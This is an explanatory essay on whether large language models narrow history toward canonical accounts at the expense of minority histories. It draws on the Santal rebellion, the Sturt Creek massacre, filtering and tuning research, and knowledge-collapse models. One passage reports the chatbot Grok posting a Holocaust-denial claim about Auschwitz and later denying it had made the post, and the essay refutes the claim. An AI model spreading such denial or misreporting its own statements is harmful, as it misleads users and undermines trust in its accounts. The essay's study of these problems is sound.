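# Do chatbots narrow history? Canonical answers in large language models and the fate of minority histories

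## What it would mean for chatbots to narrow the historical record

Many people now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude the questions about the past that they once took to a search engine, an encyclopedia or a library. A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text from patterns learned from an enormous body of writing. Several researchers have warned that these models give nearly everyone the same few standard answers, and that histories recorded in only a few sources will drop out of sight as more people rely on chatbots. Whether they are right depends on what counts as narrowing and on several questions of fact.

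### Why did the Santals rebel?

In 1855 the Santals, a people of eastern India, rose against the East India Company, which then governed Bengal. Many of them had moved in the preceding decades to a hilly tract south of the Ganges, where they cleared forest for farmland. They borrowed to buy seed and live through the first year, and soon fell into lasting debt to landlords and moneylenders. The Company's revenue from the tract rose from 6,682 rupees in 1837 to 58,033 in 1854–55. If someone asks a chatbot why the Santals rebelled and it cites debt, rising rents and corrupt local officials, its answer is accurate.

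The leaders of the rebellion, the brothers Sidhu and Kanhu Murmu, gave a different explanation. They told their military interrogators that their god, Thakur, had instructed them to rebel and had promised that British bullets would not harm them. In a proclamation from late July 1855, they ordered the Europeans to the far side of the Ganges and warned that Thakur himself would do the fighting. *Minority Histories, Subaltern Pasts*, a 1997 essay by the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty for the American Historical Association, discusses these statements and quotes an earlier historian, Ranajit Guha. Guha argued that the brothers meant what they said, since captives facing execution would have had little use for propaganda in front of hostile officers.

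The two explanations overlap, since Thakur's messages promised help against the Europeans and the moneylenders. But an answer that covers only debts and rents can be accurate and still leave out what the rebels said they were doing. The Santals' own accounts also differ. Kanhu also said in custody that he had only wanted to pay revenue directly to the government, without the middlemen, and he blamed the defeat on his troops' crimes. Santals recalling the rebellion decades later blamed it on the sins of the two brothers. A chatbot that replaced the standard economic answer with one standard Santal answer would still narrow the record.

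### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is trained on books, articles, websites and transcripts. It predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a passage, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the actual next token more probable. After a vast number of these steps, the model can plausibly continue almost any text. The information it can recall from its parameters, without looking up documents, is called its parametric memory, and this memory is uneven. According to Aeon's *Holes in the web*, an essay on the knowledge missing from the internet, ideas that appear more often or in a wider range of contexts leave a stronger imprint. Researchers call the many facts that each appear in only a few documents the long tail.

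Developers then train the model further through preference tuning, in which human or automated raters compare its answers and the training rewards the kind they prefer. This turns a program that continues text into one that responds helpfully, and also builds in somebody's idea of a good answer.

To answer a question, the model calculates the probability of each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers. Many chatbots also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system first finds documents and the model then answers from them. RAG can supply a translated proclamation that is barely present in the model's parametric memory, but only if someone has put it where the search system can find it and the system ranks it high enough to pass on.

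Researchers use the term epistemic diversity for the range of distinct valid claims, examples or explanations that a source makes available. Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of answers across repeated questions, users or models. A model's accessible diversity is the variety it shows under ordinary prompting. Its latent diversity is the variety that persistent, deliberate questioning can draw out, and is most useful to people who already know what to ask for. For example, a model might mention only rents when asked why the Santals rebelled, yet describe Thakur's orders in detail when asked what the leaders told their interrogators.

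### Three hard cases

A canonical account is the version of an event, or the example of a category, that most available sources repeat. Such accounts are often well founded, but repetition alone does not make them so. In 1868 the colonial official William Wilson Hunter wrote that the Santal rebellion had begun as an orderly march to Calcutta with a petition and turned to plunder once the food ran out. Many later scholars accepted this, although the rebels' proclamations, the case against Kanhu and the newspapers of the time do not support it.

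A minority history is the past of a people or group that the dominant record covers thinly or tells from outside. A group's size does not determine whether its past qualifies. Chakrabarty points out that Europeans are a minority of humankind, yet their histories have set the norm for everyone else's. The narrower term "minority account" means a documented version of a fact that fewer sources report than the dominant version, and it need not concern a minority group. Denial is a claim that contradicts well-established evidence about the past. All three depart from or add to what most sources say, but a chatbot has to treat each differently.

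The date the Santal rebellion began is a simple example of a minority account. The Indian state of Jharkhand commemorates it on 30 June, when the brothers are supposed to have gathered their followers. Some historians count instead from the killing of a police inspector in July. Hunter dated the killing to 7 July, and other writers to 9 July, which is the date of a magistrate's letter reporting it. A chatbot that gives only 30 June leaves out this disagreement, which is a loss for anyone studying the rebellion but hardly a wrong to the Santals.

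A harder case is Sturt Creek, in Western Australia, where Aboriginal people have told for almost a century how many of their ancestors were shot and their bodies burnt, after the murder of two white men in 1922 and the police search that followed. The account comes from a man and his son who escaped. In The Conversation's *Oral testimony of an Aboriginal massacre now supported*, two archaeologists describe how descendants took them to the site in 2009. They had searched white people's documents, diaries and newspapers and found no reference to the killings, only a police diary with four days missing. At the site they found two scatters of burnt bone, in fragments less than 20 millimetres across, and X-ray analysis indicated that the fire had burned so hot and for so long that people must have kept it going. The archaeologists report two fragments of human skull. Flinders University's *High-tech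 forensics investigates WA massacre* (2017) says only that three of the fragments may have been human, and that the evidence for human origin was strong but not conclusive.

So a chatbot would be right to report that nobody has found a written record of the massacre, but wrong to conclude that no massacre took place. The killings left very few witnesses, and people passed on the testimony in speech and painting. The small number of sources reflects who kept records on the frontier and is weak evidence about what happened. This matters politically in Australia, where some writers have argued that many reported frontier massacres were fabricated.

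Genocide denial can look like a neglected minority account, and deniers often present it as one. On 17 November 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted in French that the crematoria at Auschwitz had been designed for disinfection with the pesticide Zyklon B. The post added that the accepted history persisted because of laws against questioning it, one-sided education and a cultural taboo. *Elon Musk's Grok goes viral for reviving a long-debunked claim about Auschwitz* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) checks the claim against evidence held by the Auschwitz Memorial. The camp did use Zyklon B to delouse clothing, but the building plans show gas chambers with openings for the pesticide, and tens of thousands of witness accounts describe the killing. An SS inventory of every disinfection room in the camp complex, dated 30 July 1943, does not include the gas chambers.

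The intergovernmental International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's *The Working Definition of Holocaust Denial and Distortion* counts doubt about the principal mechanisms of the extermination as denial. Grok called its own statement false the day after making it, and in other posts denied having made it. French prosecutors added the matter to an existing investigation of X, the social network on which Grok posts, and raided the company's Paris offices in February 2026, according to PBS's *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation*.

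Both the Sturt Creek testimony and the Auschwitz claim differ from the account in most written sources. The burnt bone is consistent with the testimony, but everything known about Auschwitz contradicts the claim. This is why the definition of epistemic diversity includes only valid claims. A measure that counted all different answers would score a chatbot higher for including Holocaust denial, but models ought to converge on a question like Auschwitz. The historians Joyce Appleby, Lynn Hunt and Margaret Jacob raised a related concern in the 1990s, in a book that Chakrabarty discusses. They welcomed many narratives of a nation's past, but feared that without some shared standard of fact and evidence, nobody could judge between competing claims in public life.

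### Silences older than the chatbot

Much of what a chatbot leaves out was missing, or hard to see, long before chatbots existed. In *Silencing the Past*, the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot (1995) identified four moments when silences enter history: the making of sources, the making of archives, the making of narratives, and the making of "history in the final instance", when later generations settle what an event meant.

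The Santal case passes through all of these steps. Most of the leaders could not write, so other people wrote down their proclamations, and officers recorded their explanations under interrogation. The papers survive in translation among the Company's judicial records in London. Hunter and his successors chose what to tell from them. Historians still disagree about what the rebellion meant, and whether it was a peasant revolt or a tribal one. Language models come late in this sequence, but building and using them repeats some of these steps. Collecting training data is a kind of archive-making, and writing an answer is a small piece of narrative-making. The training data has its own gaps. According to Aeon, about 7.5 per cent of the world's population speaks Hindi, but Hindi makes up 0.2 per cent of Common Crawl, one of the largest public sources of training text, while English makes up 44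 per cent.

Trouillot insisted that different silences need different repairs, and two of the book's case studies suggest which ones a chatbot could help with. The first is about a former slave who became a colonel in the Haitian Revolution and was forgotten by later generations. The evidence for his story was already in the documents, and Trouillot needed only to rearrange it. A model with good retrieval might do something similar. The second is about the revolution as a whole, which Western historians passed over. Trouillot had no new facts to offer there. He argued that contemporaries found a successful slave revolution unthinkable, so the sources already presented it as insignificant. A model that retrieved more of those sources would retrieve more of the same assumption, and no retrieval system can recover testimony that nobody recorded.

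The historical record can narrow without ill will. Trouillot did think of silencing as something people actively do, "as a silencer silences a gun" (quoted in the magazine Overland), but Chakrabarty describes pasts that are left out without anyone intending it, because they do not fit the way historians work. He argues that historians can absorb an excluded group's story if they can tell it at all and can tell it from a position they can rationally defend. British labour history and women's history met both conditions and changed the discipline. The Santal leaders' statement does not meet them, because a historian can write that the Santals believed Thakur had ordered the rebellion but cannot, as a historian, write that Thakur ordered it. Chakrabarty calls experiences of this kind "subaltern pasts" and observes that even Guha, who set out to take the rebels seriously, ended by treating their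 explanation as a form of self-estrangement.

A chatbot can narrow the Santals' history by leaving Thakur out or by mentioning Thakur only as a belief that needs explaining. The second habit comes from the history books, and it would be unfair to hold a chatbot to a standard that sympathetic specialists do not meet. Leaving Thakur out is harder to excuse, because historians have published and discussed the statements for decades.

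### When an omission is an erasure

Every answer leaves things out, so a missing fact alone is not enough to support a charge of erasure. The clearest attempt to define what else is needed is *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a paper from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that builds systems for handling text. The paper defines erasure through six components, which anyone alleging it has to specify. Under this definition, a text that ought to reflect some base knowledge erases a target if it de-emphasizes that target compared with an alternative text that does less to repeat an unjust pattern. In the paper's worked example, an automatic summary of a news article about a police shooting says that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting". The table compares this example with the Santal answer.

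| Component | The news summary | The Santal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Target: who or what disappears | The officers' part in the death | The leaders' own explanation |
| Object of analysis: where to look | The summary | The chatbot's answer |
| Background conditions: the pattern that ought not to recur | News reports that play down police violence | Histories that treat the rebels' reasons as superstition or as a symptom |
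| Base knowledge: what the text should reflect | The original article | Published histories, including the leaders' translated statements |
| Alternative: a better text | "Police officers shot and killed him" | An answer that gives debts and rents, and adds what the leaders said about Thakur |
| De-emphasis: how the text falls short | A phrase that hides who fired | No mention of Thakur |

On these terms, the economic answer can plausibly be called erasure when the question was an open "why". If the user had asked how the Company's revenue policy contributed, the same answer would be sound, because a better one would no longer need to mention Thakur. The alternative answer reports the god's command as the motive the leaders gave, which is ordinary historical evidence. It does not list the command as a cause, so a sceptic who denies that a god's command can cause anything could still accept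 it.

Sturt Creek is a harder case for the definition, since much of the testimony may never have reached the training data. Liu and colleagues allow for such gaps. They argue that people may reasonably expect a general question-answering system trained only on English to draw on knowledge written in other languages, and that this knowledge can then count as base knowledge even though the system cannot read it. Extending the argument to unrecorded speech seems a long step, and people will disagree about whether a company owes its users an answer based on sources it never had. Liu and colleagues also reviewed nine NLP papers on erasure and found that few describe what a better output would have looked like. Without that description, a reader can learn that a model mentions one group less than another, but not how often it should have mentioned that group.

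### Homogenisation, error and bias

A single answer can erase something, but homogenisation shows up only across many answers. This is also the main way it differs from factual error. Hallucinated output is "plausible yet nonfactual", in the definition that *Critical Confabulation* (2025) adopts. Answers can be homogeneous without containing any error, as when a thousand people ask about the Santals and all receive the same correct paragraph on moneylenders. If each person were instead told of a different invented rebel leader, the answers would be varied but worthless. The Grok post on Auschwitz was an error that broke with the canonical account, so evidence of that kind cannot show that chatbots converge. The two problems would occur together if a model told everyone Hunter's doubtful story of a peaceful march to Calcutta.

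Political bias is a consistent lean towards one side. Chatbots can lean in opposite directions on current politics and still give the same three causes for a nineteenth-century rebellion. A model with no detectable lean may also give every user the same answer. Correcting a lean therefore does not bring back lost variety, and may reduce variety further if developers do it by steering every answer towards the most widely accepted version.

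### Five links

The researcher Taha Yasseri put forward an early version of the worry about history in Verfassungsblog's *The Memory Machine* (2025), an essay on collective memory, the shared picture of the past on which communities build an identity. Because models generate probable sequences of words, Yasseri argued, they tend to reproduce the dominant narratives in their training data and to push minority viewpoints aside. The essay reasons from how models work and from research on neighbouring subjects, and offers no test of historical answers. Its argument, together with later versions of it, amounts to five claims:

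1. Models converge on a few canonical answers.
2. They converge more than the sources they replace.
3. Readers take up what chatbots tell them.
4. Minority histories lose most.
5. The loss lasts.

The full worry depends on all five, and different kinds of evidence bear on each. Researchers have tested convergence by asking models the same question many times, and found that models return small canonical subsets of the possible answers. These experiments don't show whether a search engine would have done better. Yasseri contrasts chatbots with Wikipedia, where articles on the September 11 attacks sit alongside articles on the conspiracy theories about them. Yet the same essay notes that model developers have trained heavily on Wikipedia, and someone who reads only the first search result also gets only one account. Chatbots have to be compared with what people did before, and people did not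 always read widely. They may now read even less widely. Aeon cites a study in which American users of Google clicked on fewer results when an AI summary appeared above them.

The harm a narrow answer does depends on the reader, and is small for someone who doubts it or reads further. Yasseri fears an illusion of consensus, in which people mistake one source's repeated claim for agreement among many independent sources. People who hold a minority view may then keep quiet because they think they are alone, and their silence makes the view look rarer than it is. Experiments with readers would be needed to test whether chatbots have this effect on beliefs about the past.

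Even if chatbots narrowed all histories equally, the damage would be greater for those with few sources. A war with ten thousand books about it can lose most versions of its story and remain well covered, while the account of the Sturt Creek killings depends on a single line of testimony. Audits of chatbots' answers about particular peoples can show whether the damage follows this pattern.

The claim that the loss lasts is the hardest to test. Yasseri describes a feedback loop in which the output of today's models becomes training data for later ones. The AI researcher Andrew Peterson has modelled a similar process, knowledge collapse, in which the range of knowledge that people can access or actually use shrinks over time. Whether the loss lasts depends largely on where the knowledge is kept. Later historians can still consult the Santal proclamations in their London archive even if no chatbot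 ever mentions them, but oral knowledge has no archive to return to. An Indian architect described in Aeon hoped to learn how to make a particular limestone-based brick, but missed the chance when the last artisan who knew the method died.

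## Why a language model favours the standard account

The leaders of the Santal rebellion said that their god Thakur had ordered it. For a chatbot to repeat this explanation, it must reach the internet and pass the filters that developers run over web text. The model must then store it, recall it when a user asks, and rank it high enough among competing answers. The explanation can be lost at any of these steps, usually without anyone deciding to leave it out. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so outside researchers cannot trace one account through all these steps in a commercial model. They have measured most of the steps separately, on different models and mostly with material other than history.

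### Languages with little online text

The leaders' explanation of the Santal rebellion has an advantage over most oral history because officers wrote it down and historians have since quoted it in English. A Santal family's own story of the rebellion cannot enter a training set if it is only told aloud. Even if somebody writes it down in Santali and posts it online, the web holds far more text in a few large languages.

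*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) compares how strong 7,613 languages are offline with how visible they are online. The offline score combines the number of first-language speakers with a rating of how securely each generation passes the language on. The online score draws on Common Crawl data from 2023, Wikipedia, and public collections of datasets and models. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little online presence, while Icelandic has a disproportionately large presence for its roughly 320,000 speakers. About 27 per cent of languages scored above the median offline and below it online. Khanna and Li describe these as languages with millions of speakers, although an offline score above the median does not guarantee that many. They found that these languages are concentrated in Africa, South and Southeast Asia and the Indigenous regions of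 the Americas, and argue that the pattern continues colonial hierarchies.

Even text that does get online can be harder for a model to use. A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, usually splits other languages into more tokens than English. Boisnard (2026), in *The Algorithmic Unconscious*, counted tokens in matched sentences and found that Arabic needed between 1.6 and nearly 4 times as many as English, depending on the tokeniser. An Arabic document takes more computation to process and fills more of the limited space a model has for text. Boisnard also argues that models absorb North African dialects into standard Arabic and lose what is distinctive about them. This argument relies on other researchers' evaluations, which concern language rather than accounts of the past.

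### Filters that discard the page

Before training a language model, developers score web pages for quality and discard those that score low. They often use a classifier that has learned to recognise text resembling a collection of good examples. According to the review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), quality filters trained on Wikipedia and on OpenWebText (a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to) tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas. A village website about the Santal rebellion could score badly because of its style, even if its content is sound.

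Pages that a quality classifier would reject can contain real minority accounts. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected pages that a standard classifier would have removed and searched them for disagreements about facts. After checking each version against independent sources, they had 1,094 questions with more than one documented answer. Because of that check, every account in their set also appears on some better-regarded page. Accounts that exist only on rejected pages would be at greater risk of being lost, and this method cannot count them.

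Other filters target offensive language, but can also remove a group's writing or mentions of the group. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that African American Language is underrepresented in open training corpora, and that the blocklist used for the C4 training set removes a disproportionate amount of it. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited two word lists and two toxicity classifiers on sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one of the four had flagged, a blocklist of sexual vocabulary caught 76.8 per cent of those mentioning transgender people, compared with 48.5 per cent of those mentioning cisgender people. One sentence that automated systems marked for removal compared a fictional drag queen to the late activist Sylvia Rivera.

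The comparison leaves out every sentence that passed all four filters, so it cannot show what share of all writing about transgender people the blocklist would remove. Two linguistics students who judged a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 88.5 per cent of the content that the filters flagged, which suggests that much of the removal is unnecessary.

Filters do not always affect marginalised groups most. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that quality filters mainly affected mentions of men, and that the removal of toxic text did not explain this effect. None of these studies measured how filters affect historical accounts, so the claim that a filter would discard a page about Thakur is an inference from how filters treat other writing.

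### Facts that few documents repeat

Even if a page passes the filters, a model may learn little from a single mention in a vast body of text. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) established this by counting the training documents that contained both the subject of a question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents, and the study found that this relationship was causal. It estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the data.

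Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined repetition and model size in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and checked whether the nearly 9,000 references they received were real and correctly described. Some topics had millions of publications and others fewer than 50. For the 16 models in their main analysis, they fitted

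quality = σ(a log P + b log S + c)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The function σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Size and topic frequency together explained 60 per cent of the variation in quality. Smith and colleagues suggest that a model has to store more facts than it has separate dimensions for, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another. Repetition strengthens a fact's signal and a larger model has less interference. Their data fit this explanation but do not rule out others.

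The 2022 estimate about size has not held up for encyclopedic facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can produce the fact when asked. They tested storage by having the model continue the Wikipedia passage leading up to the fact, and recall by asking questions without the passage. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least-viewed fifth. It could directly recall 84.6 per cent of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages, but only 63.3 per cent of those from the least-viewed. When the model reasoned before answering, this gap shrank from about 21 percentage points to 12.5.

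When a strong model fails to give a rare fact, it has often stored the fact but can't retrieve it, which is the difference between latent and accessible diversity. Models also had more trouble when a question ran in the opposite direction to the source text, while rewording it in the same direction made no significant difference. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74 per cent in reverse.

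Wikipedia is an easy case, though, because developers are likely to favour it when they choose training data. A statement from an 1855 interrogation, quoted in a few works of history, may be much rarer than anything Calderon and colleagues tested. It also competes with a better-known answer to the same question. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which frequent facts suppressed the recall of related but rarer ones. Pan and colleagues found that models gave both versions of a disputed fact more often when more documents carried the less common one.

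### Drawing one answer from several

Suppose the Thakur explanation has survived all this. Asked why the Santals rebelled, a model might begin with debt to moneylenders (with an invented probability of 0.70), rents and corrupt officials (0.25), or Thakur's command (0.05). A real answer is a long series of token choices and could mention all three causes, but the same arithmetic applies at each choice. If the program drew an opening at random in these proportions, about 50 of every 1,000 users would get the one about Thakur.

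A setting called temperature (T) changes the proportions. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature below 1 favours the answers that were already likely, and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. At zero the program always picks the likeliest token. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) gives default temperatures of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7 for the open model families Mistral, Llama and Gemma.

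Another common setting, top-p, removes unlikely options before the draw. The program ranks the options and keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9, debt and rents together reach 0.95, so the program discards Thakur's command.

| Setting | Debt | Rents and officials | Thakur's command | Thakur openings per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cut-off | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 50 |
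| Temperature 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.018 | 18 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.005 | 4 or 5 |
| Temperature 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.006 | 0.000002 | almost none |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0 | none |

At a temperature of 0.5, a user would need more than 200 attempts on average to see the Thakur opening. With the top-p cut-off, the same question would never produce it. These results follow from the definitions, but it is uncertain which settings a particular chatbot uses.

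Raising the temperature is a poor way to recover the lost answer. At a temperature of 1.5, the probability of the Thakur opening would rise to about 0.10, but other unlikely tokens would become more likely too, including ones that make no sense. Murthy and colleagues observe that added randomness often just makes answers incoherent. *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, found that tuned models gave similar responses to open-ended prompts even at high temperatures. The paper attributes part of this to the chat template, the fixed markers that divide a conversation into turns.

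### What raters reward

A base model has learned only to predict text. Preference tuning changes its probabilities before any sampling. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that tuning shifts these probabilities towards the most familiar answers because human raters like familiar text. The paper calls this tendency typicality bias.

Their argument begins with the score, or reward, that an answer earns from raters. Let p(y) be the probability that the base model gives to answer y, and u(y) the answer's real usefulness. If raters also favour typical text, then

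reward(y) = u(y) + α log p(y)

where α measures the strength of the bias. (The original equation has a further term that depends only on the question and cancels out.) Tuning then searches for new probabilities, q(y), that earn a high reward without moving too far from the base model. A second number, β, sets the penalty for moving away. This problem has a known solution:

q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(reward(y) / β)

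The sign ∝ means "proportional to", since the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Putting the reward into the solution turns the bias term into an extra power of p(y):

q(y) ∝ p(y)^γ × exp(u(y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If raters have any typicality bias, α is above zero and the exponent γ is above 1. When several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so they differ only in the term raised to γ. This is why Zhang and colleagues call the bias a tie-breaker.

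When α equals β, the exponent is 2. Squaring 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 gives 0.49, 0.0625 and 0.0025, which rescale to about 0.88, 0.11 and 0.005. A temperature of 0.5 gives the same figures, but a user cannot undo the effect of tuning by changing a setting, because tuning alters the model itself. Sampling the tuned model at a low temperature compounds the effect. At 0.7, it would open with Thakur about once in 2,000 answers.

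The exponent of 2 is only an illustration, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of a whole answer, and β varies between training runs. The example also assumes that the two answers are equally useful, in which case tuning raises the odds of the debt answer over the Thakur answer from 14:1 to 196:1. Raters could cancel that change by judging the Thakur answer more useful by about 2.6 times β. But a rater who has read only the economic explanation might mark the Thakur answer as an error, which would lower its score further, apart from any preference for familiar text.

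The evidence for the bias itself is fairly good. Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers for correctness and overall helpfulness, and selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. They then measured the probability that two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, assigned to each answer. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, both clearly above zero. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 42 to 47 per cent higher odds of getting the better helpfulness score. Matching answers on correctness does not rule out every other explanation, however. A more predictable answer may also be clearer, which would have given raters good reason to prefer it.

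In four further datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one in roughly 54 to 62 per cent of pairs, depending on the dataset and base model. The paired answers were not matched for correctness, and GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of the datasets. The tests measured the bias on general prompts, not on history in particular, so its effect on answers about the Santals is an inference from the formula.

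Murthy and colleagues compared preference-tuned models with versions that lacked this training. They used five pairs of open 7-billion-parameter models and simulated groups of people by varying the temperature or the text before the question. In one task the models named the colour they associated with each of 199 words. In the other they judged which of two animals or politicians was more like a third. The study measured variety between simulated people, so that inconsistency within one person's answers would not count as a difference of outlook.

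No model matched the variety of human answers in the colour task, and few came close in the other task. Models with preference tuning generally showed less variety than their counterparts without it, although the Gemma pair was an exception at some settings. The average reduction was only about 0.5 on the colour measure, on which people scored 15.8, so most of the shortfall was present without preference tuning. People disagreed more about politicians than about animals, but the models mostly did not. Murthy and colleagues speculate that developers may have tuned political subjects more heavily. If so, contested history might get similar treatment, but the experiment did not test this.

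The comparison leaves out the only raw base model, which gave too many unusable answers to score. This left the only model trained on human preferences without a counterpart. The remaining pairs all used ratings from AI systems, so they show that preference tuning can reduce variety, but not that human taste is responsible. The models are also far smaller and older than those behind the main chatbots of late 2026.

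Other kinds of tuning have less predictable effects. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, can leave the model's answers either less varied or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the data. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) reports that base models can recall facts better than their instruction-tuned versions, so tuning may also make stored facts harder to retrieve. Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the lost variety by asking tuned models for several answers at once, each with its probability.

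### Written rules about contested subjects

The processes described so far can remove Thakur even if nobody involved has an opinion about the Santals. Companies deliberately choose their filters and instruct their raters, but the loss of a particular account is a side effect, or statistical pruning. In deliberate pruning, someone writes a rule about what a model may say on a subject. Boisnard similarly distinguishes between erasure that emerges from training and limits that companies program in for safety, and notes that the effects of those limits across languages and cultures remain largely unexamined.

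In the 2025 version of its published rules, the Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to describe the significant views on a disputed subject fairly, explain how much support each has, and give them attention accordingly. This is a sensible defence against denial, but its effect on minority accounts depends on what counts as support. The Sturt Creek testimony would get almost no space if a model counted written sources, but a good deal more if it weighed the evidence, including the burnt bone.

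The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, takes a similar position. Under it, Claude should give balanced information on genuinely contested questions but avoid false balance where the evidence is clear. Claude should also be wary of flattening the world's diversity, a concern directly relevant to minority histories. Both documents state aims, and only tests of the models' answers can show whether training achieves them.

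In the United States, an executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", sets requirements for language models that federal agencies buy. The models must prioritise historical accuracy and objectivity, acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and avoid favouring "ideological dogmas", for which the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. The clause on uncertainty would support giving more than one date for the start of the Santal rebellion. But the clause on dogma could narrow a chatbot's answers if a developer, unsure how officials will interpret it, trains the model to give the most familiar version of a disputed event.

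China's rules go further because they cover generative AI services offered to the public. The interim measures in force since August 2023 require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that damages the country's image, undermines national unity or breaks other laws. A 2018 law, for example, bans distorting or denigrating the deeds of the country's heroes and martyrs. A chatbot that questioned the official story of a revolutionary hero could therefore put its operator in breach, even if documents supported its doubts.

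Some of this pruning is visible in guardrails, separate models that check prompts and answers for forbidden content. Stranisci and colleagues ran three of them on sentences that had passed all four training filters in their audit. "Politically Sensitive" accounted for 22.8 per cent of the flags raised by Qwen3Guard, a guardrail made by the Chinese company Alibaba, including those it marked only as controversial. Meta's Llama Guard most often flagged sentences for intellectual property and privacy. The audit did not separate out sentences about history, so it does not show which accounts of the past Qwen3Guard treats as politically sensitive.

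Users may recognise deliberate pruning when it produces a refusal or a stock phrase. Statistical pruning is harder to notice because the answer reads fluently and nothing seems to be missing. None of the rules described here gives a company an obvious reason to suppress what the Santal leaders said. If a chatbot leaves Thakur out, it is more likely because few documents mention him and because tuning and sampling favour the answer about debt.

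## Theories of what convergence does to a society's knowledge

Even if chatbots rarely mention the Santal leaders' god, historians' books about the rebellion still do. Whether the omission does lasting damage depends on who keeps reading those books, what they write afterwards, and what later models and readers learn from. Researchers have several theories of this process, nearly all of them mathematical models or small simulations. Their results follow from their assumptions, so the assumptions matter more than the headline figures.

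### Peterson's simulation of knowledge collapse

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, simulated a community of 25 people who can learn in the traditional way or through a cheaper AI source. The model represents all the knowledge they could find as a bell-shaped curve (a Student's t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom), with common ideas near the centre and rare ones in the two tails. Peterson calls this a metaphor and does not claim that truth has such a shape. In the Santal case, debt and rents would lie near the centre and Thakur's command in a tail.

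In each round, a person can sample the whole curve, sample the AI source, or do nothing. Sampling the whole curve, as someone does by working in an archive, takes more resources. The AI source takes fewer, but covers only the part of the curve within 0.75 standard deviations of the centre and so leaves out more than two-fifths of it.

Public knowledge is a second curve, fitted to the 100 most recent samples from either source. Peterson measures how far this curve, q, lies from the true one, p, with the Hellinger distance:

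H(p, q) = (1/√2) × √( ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx )

The distance is 0 when the curves are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. People earn a reward for moving public knowledge towards the truth. If a new sample cuts the distance from 0.5 to 0.4, the person who found it earns 0.1, multiplied by a factor that varies from person to person because some are keener or better researchers than others.

People don't know in advance what a sample will be worth, so they estimate each source's value from earlier rewards. A learning rate (0.05 by default) sets how quickly they revise the estimate. This lets the community correct itself. When everyone neglects the tails, samples from them become more valuable, and people who notice have a reason to return to the archive.

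Every ten rounds a new generation arrives and assumes the public curve it inherits is the full range of knowledge. It then searches only within that range, and the AI source's limits shrink to match. After nine generations, the distance from the truth was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full ones, and 0.22 when they were 20 per cent cheaper. Peterson reports in the summary that public beliefs were 2.3 times further from the truth with the discount than without it.

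Other settings gave very different results. If the AI source reached two standard deviations from the centre, leaving out only about 5 per cent of the curve, the effect was minimal. Faster learning could make up for a bigger discount. Without new generations, the tails thinned, but the curve then held steady instead of collapsing.

### Do the premises hold for history?

A real chatbot does not cut the tails off cleanly. A more specific question can often still draw out rare accounts, as Peterson's own test of four models from 2023 and 2024 suggests. When asked which philosophers had written about human well-being, the models kept returning to names such as Aristotle, even when the question included the word "diverse". Asking for philosophers from a named region raised an evenness index from 0.55 to 0.86, where 1 means that every name appears equally often. But a user has to think of naming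 a region. Some measurements also suggest that newer models give more varied answers than older ones. The simulation's results change a lot with the cut-off, so its relevance to real chatbots depends heavily on how narrow their ordinary answers are.

Peterson also assumes that the traditional source covers everything, but historical sources have the silences Trouillot describes. Most people who ask a chatbot about the Santals would not otherwise have gone to an archive, so the simulation compares AI with an unusually good alternative.

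In the simulation, AI makes only common knowledge easier to obtain. In practice, a chatbot can also translate a proclamation or help a reader through a difficult court record, which makes rare material easier to use. If AI in the simulation also made rare knowledge easier to obtain, people would have less reason to stay with common knowledge.

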